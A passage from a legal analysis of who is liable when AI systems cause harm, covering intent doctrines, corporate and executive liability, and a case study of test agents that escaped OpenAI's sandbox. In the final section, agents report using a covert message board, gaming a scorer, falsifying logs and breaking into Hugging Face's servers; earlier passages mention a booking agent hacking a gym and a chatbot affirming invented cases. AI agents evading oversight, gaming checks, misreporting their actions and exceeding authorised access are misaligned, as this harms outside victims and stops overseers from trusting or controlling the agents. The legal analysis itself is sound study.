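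AISI's test results from July 2026 strengthen this argument, because anyone who repeated the exercise unchanged would be taking a risk they plainly knew about. However, it is hard to find a crime that fits. In many states, recklessly putting someone in danger of death or serious injury is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. But under the CFAA, recklessness matters only after someone has intentionally gained access. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could create new offenses for deploying inadequately controlled AI in high-risk settings, although they warn that broad ones could discourage innovation.

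Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, the law treats a person who deliberately avoids the truth as knowing it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that the company could not escape liability by claiming not to know about the rival's patent. Gervais and Nay argue that a developer that declines to stress-test an opaque system may be in a similar position. This probably goes too far, because the Court required a defendant to believe that a fact was highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who suspected that agents were leaving a test network and told staff to stop recording their traffic would fit that test much better. Even then, wilful blindness can only substitute for knowledge, so it would not satisfy a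 law that requires a conscious objective.

Criminal negligence is easier to prove because the defendant need not have noticed the risk. The conduct must be a gross departure from reasonable care, which is worse than a civil claim requires. Criminal negligence is enough for few serious crimes, and the main ones involve a death. It might cover a developer that connected an untested agent to hospital equipment and killed a patient, but not one whose agent emptied a bank account. Krook adds that English law is reluctant to punish people for failing to act, though this is less of an obstacle here because releasing a model is itself an act.

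Companies don't have minds either, so courts attribute their employees' mental states to them. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts traditionally considered only the mental states of the few senior people who made up the company's "controlling mind", but a 2023 act extended the rule to senior managers for economic crimes.

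In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew. Suppose one engineer knows that a model tends to attack outside computers, and another knows that a test network has an open internet connection. Under this approach, the company knows both facts. But combining their knowledge doesn't create an intention to break into anyone's computer if neither engineer had one. Other courts have also been wary of using the approach to prove a guilty state of mind. The model's own "knowledge" can't supply the missing intent, because the model isn't an employee.

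### The programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, considered whose knowledge counts when software makes a deal without human involvement. B2C2 ran a trading program on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Maxime Boonen, who wrote the program, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the exchange had too few orders for the program to work out a normal price.

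In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that supplied most of its exchange's orders. With few orders left, the exchange's software treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay it. The software bought ether for them at the best price available, B2C2's fallback price of about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

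Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known or should have known. The majority held that the programs had done what their programmers wrote, so the knowledge that mattered was Boonen's. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. It found that he had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The court also considered anything he learned up to the time of the trades, so a programmer who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it can't rely on having been unaware of the fault when writing the program.

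One judge, Lord Mance, dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He thought it obvious that such a trader would have suspected a system error, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

*Quoine* is a contract case, so it doesn't settle what a prosecutor would have to prove, but its approach of asking what the programmer knew would cover a developer who deliberately builds a trap. That approach is much less useful when a model does something its developer never considered. The court relied on the program being deterministic, which it explained in two ways: the same input always produced the same output, and the program could not develop its own responses. A chatbot with its randomness turned off may meet the first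 description but not the second, because no programmer chose its answers, and its programmers will usually have known nothing about a particular answer. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the event. But it relies on what a person would have known rather than what they did know, so it can justify canceling a trade more easily than sending someone to prison.

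### Texas's intent-based AI law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, centers on intent. An earlier draft would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The final act instead forbids developing or deploying AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It also bans AI made with the sole intent of violating constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material or certain sexual deepfakes.

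The word "intentionally" excludes most of the failures that have led to lawsuits. A company violates the act if it builds a chatbot to talk people into suicide, but not if the chatbot does so because of bad training, even if testing would have revealed the problem. Even a company that learns of the problem might not violate the act, because knowing that a product has an effect is different from aiming for it. If a hiring tool rejects far more women than men, the difference alone doesn't prove that its maker intended to discriminate.

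Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't. A company also has a defense if it finds the violation through its own testing, which gives it a reason to test. Victims can't sue under the act, so they still depend on ordinary tort law. Supporters can fairly say that companies know what is forbidden and don't have to fear penalties for honest mistakes. But people who build AI for the forbidden purposes will often be breaking another law already, and the act doesn't cover an agent that commits a crime on its own.

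### Looking for intent in the AI

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes filling the gap by looking for intent in the AI and attributing it to the deployer. If an agent hacked someone, a court would read its chain of thought to see whether it had recognized that it was hacking. If there were no chain of thought, the court could use other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or its actual response. This approach would sometimes protect the deployer. If a chatbot told a customer how to buy a gun and had no reason to suspect that he was a terrorist, neither the chatbot nor its deployer would be at fault.

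The commenter who compared AI to a truck thought a rule that depends on an AI's mental state would backfire, because it would never make anyone liable. The commenter argued that machines have no mental states and that jurors would be unlikely to believe otherwise. The commenter added that when the law calls a company or a ship negligent, it is because a human employee or crew member was negligent.

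The post's author replied that the test makes no claim about consciousness. Gervais and Nay similarly argue that legal intent has always been a practical tool for allocating responsibility. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. A Virginia court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Jurors in criminal cases can't observe intent either, so they have to infer it from what the defendant did.

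The reply is convincing for contracts, where people need to be able to rely on appearances. It is weaker for crimes. Jurors who infer intent from conduct are drawing a conclusion about a mind, and a defendant can rebut it by showing that he was confused or mistaken. Gervais and Nay accept this limit. They would not attribute criminal intent to an AI, because punishment requires someone who can be blamed, and they think civil liability or regulation is often more suitable. The commenter is therefore probably right about existing criminal statutes. But a legislature could write a new statute that defined an AI's "intent" by its behavior, and jurors could apply it without deciding whether machines have minds.

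They would then have to decide how far to trust the record. Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer it attacked was simulated. A human hacker who honestly believed this would have a good defense, so Anthropic's or AISI's lawyers could quote the model's reasoning to argue that it was innocent too. A company would also benefit from training its agents to write innocent-sounding explanations, which would make the record less useful for monitoring the agents.

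Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest a more cautious use of the same evidence. A court would examine how an AI pursued goals, predicted results and applied safeguards, but only to learn about the choices of the people behind it. In one of their examples, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Records showing that the developer had rewarded its agents for collecting data by any means would be good evidence against the developer, but records showing only that the agent was persistent would not establish whether anyone had wanted it to break the law.

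### Standards that need no mental state

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that current AI does not have intentions as humans do, but they don't want this to protect the people who use it from liability. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the AI had acted reasonably. Where the law holds humans to a stricter standard than reasonableness, as it does for a financial adviser who must put clients first, they would apply that standard to the AI's work.

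Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the reason for requiring a guilty mind doesn't apply to an AI. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker had some awareness that the words were threatening, because fear of a mistaken prosecution might otherwise stop people from saying lawful things. An AI has no such fear and no liberty to protect. This is true of the AI but less true of its developer, which may respond to the threat of lawsuits by making its chatbot refuse to discuss public figures at all. Ayres and Balkin answer that courts don't normally give speech extra protection just because listeners want to hear it.

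Ayres and Balkin's proposal would remove the actual malice requirement for companies that design chatbots, but Walters would still have lost, because he also lost on negligence. They want the law to presume that an AI intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, which suggests liability whenever a human with that intent would be liable. But they also want to judge companies by reasonable care, which suggests that a careful developer would not be liable even then. In their defamation and copyright examples, they mostly use the reasonable care standard.

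In December 2023, Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would have made people responsible for an AI system's violations of securities law without proof of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations. The bill never became law, but it would have removed the need to establish whether a trading program had intent.

This approach suits fines and damages better than prison. Applied to hacking, it could allow people to be convicted for carelessness, when the crime now requires a conscious objective. Krook comes close to this by proposing that some users be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. As how agents behave becomes better known, that rule could lead to the conviction of a user who only wanted an agent to book a fitness class.

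## Which people and companies can be held liable

Under the bug analogy, a court would look for a responsible person or company, and there may be several. Axios notes that one failure can involve the company that made the model, the cloud provider that hosts it, a business that customized it and the user who gave it a task. A victim can sue any or all of them. Each is liable for its own wrongs, and a company may also be liable for what its staff did.

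### When a chatbot speaks for a company

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt had asked about them after his grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. A reader's comment under TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes its reasoning that Air Canada was "responsible for all the information on its website", whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

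Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that a person reasonably relies on. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The claim avoided the economic loss rule because a business can owe its customers a duty to be careful about what it tells them. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to almost any business whose chatbot answers customers' questions. It would be little help to someone who had never dealt with the business.

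A deployer that compensates a customer may try to recover the money from its supplier. In another TidBITS reader's hypothetical example, a rented Tesla drives its customer off a bridge, the customer sues Hertz, and Hertz may then sue Tesla. The outcome between two companies depends heavily on their contract. A liability cap like the one in Timberline's license could leave the deployer with most of the loss, even if the developer caused the failure.

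### Why software does not count as staff

Vicarious liability makes employers pay for torts their staff commit at work. Courts usually justify it on the grounds that the employer controls the work, profits from it and can spread the cost through prices and insurance. All these reasons seem to apply equally to a company that replaces its staff with AI.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a tort its employee committed. Software has no legal duty of care and can't commit a tort, so a company can't be vicariously liable for what its software does. The company is liable only for its own carelessness, or under product liability law if it made or sold the software.

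Suppose a pharmacy assistant misreads a label and tells a caller to take twice the safe dose. The pharmacy is liable if the assistant was careless, even if it had trained the assistant well. If a voice agent makes the same mistake, the caller has to show that the pharmacy was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising it. If courts treated the agent as an employee, the caller would only have to show that a careful assistant would have read the label correctly.

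Courts would then have to decide whose employee the agent was. A bank might rent an AI customer service agent from a software company that built it on OpenAI's model. The bank sets the tasks, the software company writes the instructions, and OpenAI trained the model. When one company lends a worker to another, courts often ask which company controlled the work that caused the harm. With an AI agent, that could be a different company from one failure to the next.

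Courts would also have to decide what counts as the agent's work. Yao compares an agent that drifts to a new goal to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving work to pursue private business. But an AI agent has no private business, so a court might instead treat almost everything it does as work, including things nobody wanted.

In *Whodunit?*, a 2026 student article, Pearson rejects treating an AI as an employee because the AI acts for the person using it, which would make that user the employer. An ordinary user can't train or supervise a model, and may not know that a product contains one. This is a good objection to making consumers liable as employers, but a much weaker one for an airline or a bank, which can test an agent and limit its powers.

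Agency law can already apply when the alleged agent is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, whose software screens applications, had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. The court was willing to treat the company, not its software, as an agent. Pearson notes that the court thought a supplier would not be liable if a customer deliberately used innocuous software to discriminate.

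### Executives and engineers

Limited liability protects a company's shareholders from paying its debts, but it doesn't protect the people who work there from liability for their own wrongs. If the UPS driver forgot the parking brake, both the driver and UPS are liable. People aren't liable just because they hold a senior position or have a careless colleague. Victims rarely sue individual employees, because the company can pay more and it is hard to trace a failure to one engineer among hundreds.

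Engineers face the most legal risk when they know their code has an illegal purpose. In 2017 a federal judge sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison for helping to develop software that cheated on emissions tests. An engineer whose model unexpectedly learns to deceive people has done nothing comparable, though one who discovers the deception and helps to hide it might have.

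Executives and directors can also be liable for negligence. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman in a California condominium complex installed outdoor lights because she was afraid of crime. The board ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. California's Supreme Court held that she could sue the directors personally, because she alleged that they knew of the danger, had the power to reduce it and failed to act reasonably.

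A plaintiff suing an executive still has to say what that executive did. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed trademark claims against OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman but let claims against the company proceed (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Must Face ‘Open AI’ Trademark Owner’s Infringement Claims*, 2025). Courthouse News reports that the judge required claims against a corporate officer to identify specific action by that officer.

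### The lawsuits against Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes it as the first state lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged shortcomings. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims against the company, and all but the fraud claim are also against Altman. The nine claims against both include negligence, gross negligence, defective design, public nuisance and unfair or deceptive business practices.

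The complaint alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and, as in *Raine*, that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. The second allegation is the stronger basis for personal liability because it describes a particular decision about a known concern. Florida would still need to show that more testing would probably have prevented some of the harm. The complaint also quotes former colleagues who accuse Altman of lying, but a reputation for dishonesty doesn't prove he was careless about a particular danger. The product liability claims look weaker against him than against OpenAI because the company made and supplied ChatGPT.

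Under Florida's consumer protection law, a violation is willful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state doesn't have to prove what Altman actually knew. Each willful violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. Uthmeier said the penalties could reach billions of dollars. Reaching $1 billion would take at least 100,000 violations, so the total would depend largely on whether a court counts each advertisement, user or conversation as a violation.

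OpenAI told NPR that it had built strong protections for minors, including age prediction and parental controls. It moved the case to federal court, where Judge Cannon was to oversee it (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The case returned to state court in September because the federal court had no jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On September 28, Uthmeier asked for an order barring OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). An order against Altman himself could still bind him if he left OpenAI.

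In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. The *Complaint* (2026), filed by her lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote fake psychological reports that he used to harass her. It also alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for content about mass casualty weapons, but that a human reviewer decided the deactivation was a mistake and OpenAI restored the account. When Doe reported him that November, OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing.

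Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, which usually covers acts such as lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. It fits her allegations well, because OpenAI could have kept the account closed without understanding the model's weights. The claim against Altman is harder to connect to her injuries, because the complaint alleges that he directed ChatGPT's development and rushed GPT-4o's launch in 2024, not that he restored the account. The reviewer who allegedly approved the account isn't a defendant.

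Altman is also a defendant in many of the suits over suicides and delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge combined the management of 13 cases against him and OpenAI in January. The court was still organizing them by August, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes the appointment of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. OpenAI and Altman also face a separate federal suit from the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams. Courthouse News reports that a judge declined to halt that suit on account of a similar state case. None of these rulings decides whether Altman is personally liable.

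Even if he is held liable, OpenAI may be able to pay the damages for him. Delaware, where OpenAI's main entities are incorporated, lets a company cover an officer's damages in a suit by an outsider if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct served the company. An executive named in a suit may therefore lose no money, but the suit can still damage their reputation, and it gives them a personal reason to keep evidence of careful decisions.

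### When a job title is almost enough

Some American criminal laws allow executives to be convicted of offenses they neither took part in nor knew about. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors only need to show that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found signs of rats in an Acme warehouse, and Park knew of the problem but had left it to his staff. He was fined $50 on each of five counts. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld heavier penalties, three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

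The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs and medical devices. Some environmental laws also mention these officers, but their criminal provisions often still require a guilty or careless state of mind. An AI system that reads medical scans can be a medical device, so the head of a company that sold one in violation of federal rules could face a misdemeanor charge. No comparable federal offense covers the release of an unsafe chatbot or general-purpose agent.

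Legislators could extend the responsible corporate officer doctrine to AI, but it would have to work differently from the law in *Park*, which involved rats in a warehouse, a problem people know how to fix. An executive can defend against a responsible officer charge by showing that preventing the violation was impossible, and an AI executive might say this about a failure that no researcher could have fixed. Prosecutors would reply that the executive could have delayed the release.

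### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have readily held lawyers responsible for what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and relied on nonexistent cases it generated. When he asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT answered that they were. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm. By November 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 500 cases worldwide involving invented material in court filings. Some of the people responsible were not lawyers, and not every case ended in a sanction.

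Pearson sees signs of leniency in *United States v. Cohen* (2024). Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, used Google's chatbot Bard and passed the cases it invented to his lawyer, who filed them. The judge called the lawyer's conduct perhaps grossly negligent but didn't sanction him, because the lawyer had believed in good faith that the cases came from a reputable source.

*Cohen* is weak evidence that judges will protect careless AI users. Because the judge had raised the problem himself, the rules allowed him to impose a sanction only for bad faith, whether or not AI was involved. In *Mata*, the judge found bad faith largely because the lawyers had stood by the cases after learning that nobody could find them. Cases about lawyers are also a poor guide to how courts will treat other users, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file and can look up a citation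 without knowing how a chatbot works.

### Drivers and the moral crumple zone

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Police concluded that she had been watching a television show on her phone, though her lawyers said she had only been listening to it.

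The National Transportation Safety Board considered Vasquez's distraction the probable cause. It also found that Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and that the company supervised its operators poorly. Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

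Kevin Riad was using Autopilot in December 2019 when his Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged Riad but not Tesla. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years of probation in 2023.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people like Vasquez can take the blame for a system's failure even if they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, so a company that assigns someone to do it can expect lapses.

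Vasquez and Riad were partly at fault, because either could have braked. But prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat, which supports Elish's worry. A prosecutor has to prove serious fault beyond a reasonable doubt, which is easier against one distracted driver than against a company whose bad decisions involved many employees. Civil law is better suited to claims against companies. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and the *Benavides* jury found both the driver and Tesla at fault.

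AI agents could put ordinary office workers in Vasquez's position. Suppose an agent asks an employee to approve 300 actions a day, and one approved action deletes a customer's files. The deployer could argue that the employee's approval caused the loss. A court should ask whether the employee had enough time and information to notice the problem. If not, the approval step is better evidence that the deployer's design was careless than that the employee was careless.

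### Whether ordinary users need a shield

Pearson proposes that users should not be liable for mere negligence when an AI they are using does something that would be a tort or a crime. The plaintiff or prosecutor would have to prove recklessness, which Pearson defines as having thought of the possibility and ignored it. Users would lose this protection if they had technical knowledge of AI, had experienced the same model doing something similar before, or had deliberately chosen a model that was obviously designed to be dangerous. The exception for previous experience adapts an old rule about pets, under which owners become strictly liable once they know their animal is dangerous.

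Liability for a user's careless mistakes would move to the developer, or to the company that marketed the model, if different. Pearson argues that users who feared liability would avoid many harmless requests, while developers know more about which requests cause trouble and can block those.

The argument about developers is sensible, but careful users don't need the shield. Pearson imagines an elderly blogger who unknowingly repeats a false accusation that an AI invented. If a reasonable blogger would not have known of the risk, this blogger wasn't negligent. The shield would therefore mainly protect people who should have known better. It would also make companies pay for their users' carelessness, which is close to the strict liability that Pearson says could discourage AI development.

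The exception for technical knowledge could also remove most of the protection. Pearson suggests that a company could require new users to take a tutorial on AI's dangers, after which they would lose the protection. Every developer would have a reason to add a tutorial, and most users would probably click through it as they do with terms of service.

Some TidBITS readers favor holding users responsible if they know the risks. One argues that people who know that agents tend to break the law, and still give them the power to do so, may be liable, like someone who gives car keys to a habitual drunk driver. This is also negligent entrustment, but by the user, so it would need little new law.

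Deciding which risks the user knew about is difficult. Most people know that AI makes mistakes, but they may not realize that a booking agent might break into a website. Another reader distinguishes an agent that does its task badly from one that does something completely unexpected, and expects court outcomes to be much less predictable in the second case. As with developers, a specific warning, such as a report that the same agent had hacked another booking site, should count for far more than a general one.

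### Who answers for the gym booking

A good test of these rules is the case of the Australian whose AI agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a full fitness class. Suppose the gym spent $3,000 investigating and had a legal claim that could cover that kind of financial loss.

| Rule | When the user pays | When the company running the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | A reasonable user would have guarded against the risk of hacking | It was careless in testing or restricting the agent |
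| Pearson's shield | He thought of the risk and ignored it, or was careless and an exception applies | It was careless, or the shield moves the user's liability to it |
| AI treated as an employee | He counts as the employer, even if he was careful | It counts as the employer, even if it was careful |

Under ordinary negligence law, the user would probably avoid liability. People also ask human assistants to get them places in full classes, and the obvious way to do that is to wait for a cancellation. Pearson's shield would therefore change little unless the user had reason to expect hacking. The company has a weaker defense if it could have detected the agent's attempts to bypass a website's controls and stopped it.

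Treating an AI agent as its user's employee could make an innocent user pay for harm the agent causes. A human assistant who hacked the gym to please an employer might well be acting within the scope of the job, even if the employer would have forbidden it. This is a strong reason not to treat consumers as employers of AI agents. Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to take primary responsibility, and that the companies hosting and deploying a model may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. The company that ran the booking agent could at least have tested it on other bookings.

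The user would lose much of this sympathy if he learned what the agent had done and took the place anyway. When a human agent exceeds their authority, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit can become responsible for the act. A court might not apply that rule to software. But if the user sent the same agent to book another full class and it hacked the gym again, he could hardly claim to be surprised, and Pearson would no longer protect him either.

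## The Hugging Face break-in tested against existing law

Most public knowledge of the July 2026 break-in comes from two reports published that August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own agents' conduct. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, whose team spent six days at OpenAI. METR and OpenAI agreed on a scope that excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. Nearly all the evidence on those two subjects comes from OpenAI.

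### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack a piece of test software. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and some of them discovered they could leave each other messages through it.

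Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used this unofficial message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that seem to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat and found a route to the internet. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

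The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR, which analyzed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the passing answer to any of their tasks. They didn't use this method because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up.

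According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, then announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, after an alert about its own network. It then stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and went public the following day. On July 25 it shut down the research model that had done most of the damage.

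### Whether OpenAI was careless

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, where OpenAI is based, OpenAI could not rely on the rule that people need not protect strangers from someone else's wrongdoing, because it had started the agents and told them to hack. It is less clear whether OpenAI's duty of care covers the kind of loss Hugging Face suffered.

On breach, Hugging Face's best evidence would be the sequence of events in OpenAI's own report.

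| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Its report mentions no response |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes |
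| July 7 | No new warning reported | Restarted its hacking tests |

The agents were back on the internet on July 8.

A participant in the thread under *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* compared the agents to earthmoving machines behind a chicken-wire fence, because OpenAI already knew that its models could find unknown security flaws, would take harmful actions for trivial goals, and could evade its guardrails. OpenAI had nonetheless left them working for more than an hour with no person watching. The participant thought reasonable care meant testing on hardware with no electronic connection to the internet.

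OpenAI's containment was stronger than a chicken-wire fence, since it had several layers of control. But the comparison is worse for OpenAI in another way. The table shows that by July 7 OpenAI had found that some of its AI systems had already broken through part of the containment, and had fixed the gap and restarted the systems.

Someone else in the thread took the opposite view, writing, "Possibly no-one was negligent by legal standards." Nobody had intended the break-in, and another comment said the agents had worked as designed and that there was no known way to design such behavior out. OpenAI's report gives this view some support. The company fixed the known problems within two days, but the agents then escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning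 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

These are reasonable points, but they don't explain the decision to restart. Agents that had found one unknown flaw were likely to look for another, and if nobody can train the behavior out of them, that is a reason to build stronger barriers. The leaders' ignorance is also a weak defense, because negligence depends on what the company should have known, and other staff had seen the warning signs. As *The T.J. Hooper* showed, a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, but jurors are supposed to ignore hindsight. A judge would probably let a jury decide, and OpenAI would find the July 7 restart hard to defend.

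### Foreseeability and causation

OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorization. If a court described the risk that narrowly, Hugging Face might lose. A fairer description is that agents told to hack, with their safety filters off, might hack a computer outside the test. That is specific enough to suggest a precaution, and the warnings in May and June pointed to it.

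Hugging Face could show that it was a foreseeable victim. On May 26, agents in an unrelated project used login credentials that other people had left exposed online to write files to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July break-in, but foreseeability doesn't require a connection. When anyone at OpenAI learned of the May activity also matters, and Hugging Face would need OpenAI's internal records to find out.

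Causation would depend on which precaution Hugging Face blamed OpenAI for omitting. Stopping the test on June 27 might have changed nothing, because OpenAI could have fixed the known flaws and restarted, as it did ten days later. Delaying the tests until the agents had no direct or indirect connection to the internet would almost certainly have prevented the break-in. Because the missing barrier would be enough to show causation, Hugging Face would not need to compare the failure rates of carelessly and carefully trained models.

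OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is less of an admission than it sounds, because an alert does not stop anything by itself, and staff let the test continue after an alert on June 27. Hugging Face would answer that the jury has to consider what would have happened if staff had responded reasonably to the alert, even though they let the test continue after the earlier one.

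Hugging Face might be unable to use this monitoring as proof of carelessness, because OpenAI adopted it after the break-in. Courts can admit evidence of such measures for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Hugging Face can instead point to OpenAI's practice before July, when it was already monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents but focused much less on research tests.

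Under California's AB 316, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. It could still argue that weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems contributed to the breach, which might reduce any damages.

Both sides would rely on the agents' logs, and the reports seem to conflict about how reliable those logs are. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and OpenAI may have been looking at different records. The falsifications METR found were small tests aimed at fooling the automated scorer, so they probably wouldn't change the outcome of a lawsuit, but an expert would have to check.

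### What Hugging Face could recover

Even if Hugging Face proved all of this, it might not recover much. One participant in the forum thread thought it could not sue because it had not been meaningfully harmed. Another replied that it could claim cleanup costs, such as hiring investigators to check that the agents had left no hidden way back in. That person expected Hugging Face not to sue, because technically sophisticated companies find it safer to stay on good terms and share information.

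Clean-up costs are a financial loss, so the economic loss rule could defeat even this claim. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a gas storage facility drove thousands of people from their homes, and nearby businesses sued for lost income. California's Supreme Court held that the gas company owed them no duty to prevent purely financial losses. Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses because the agents entered and changed its own systems. It could argue that these changes were property damage, but courts disagree about whether altering data counts.

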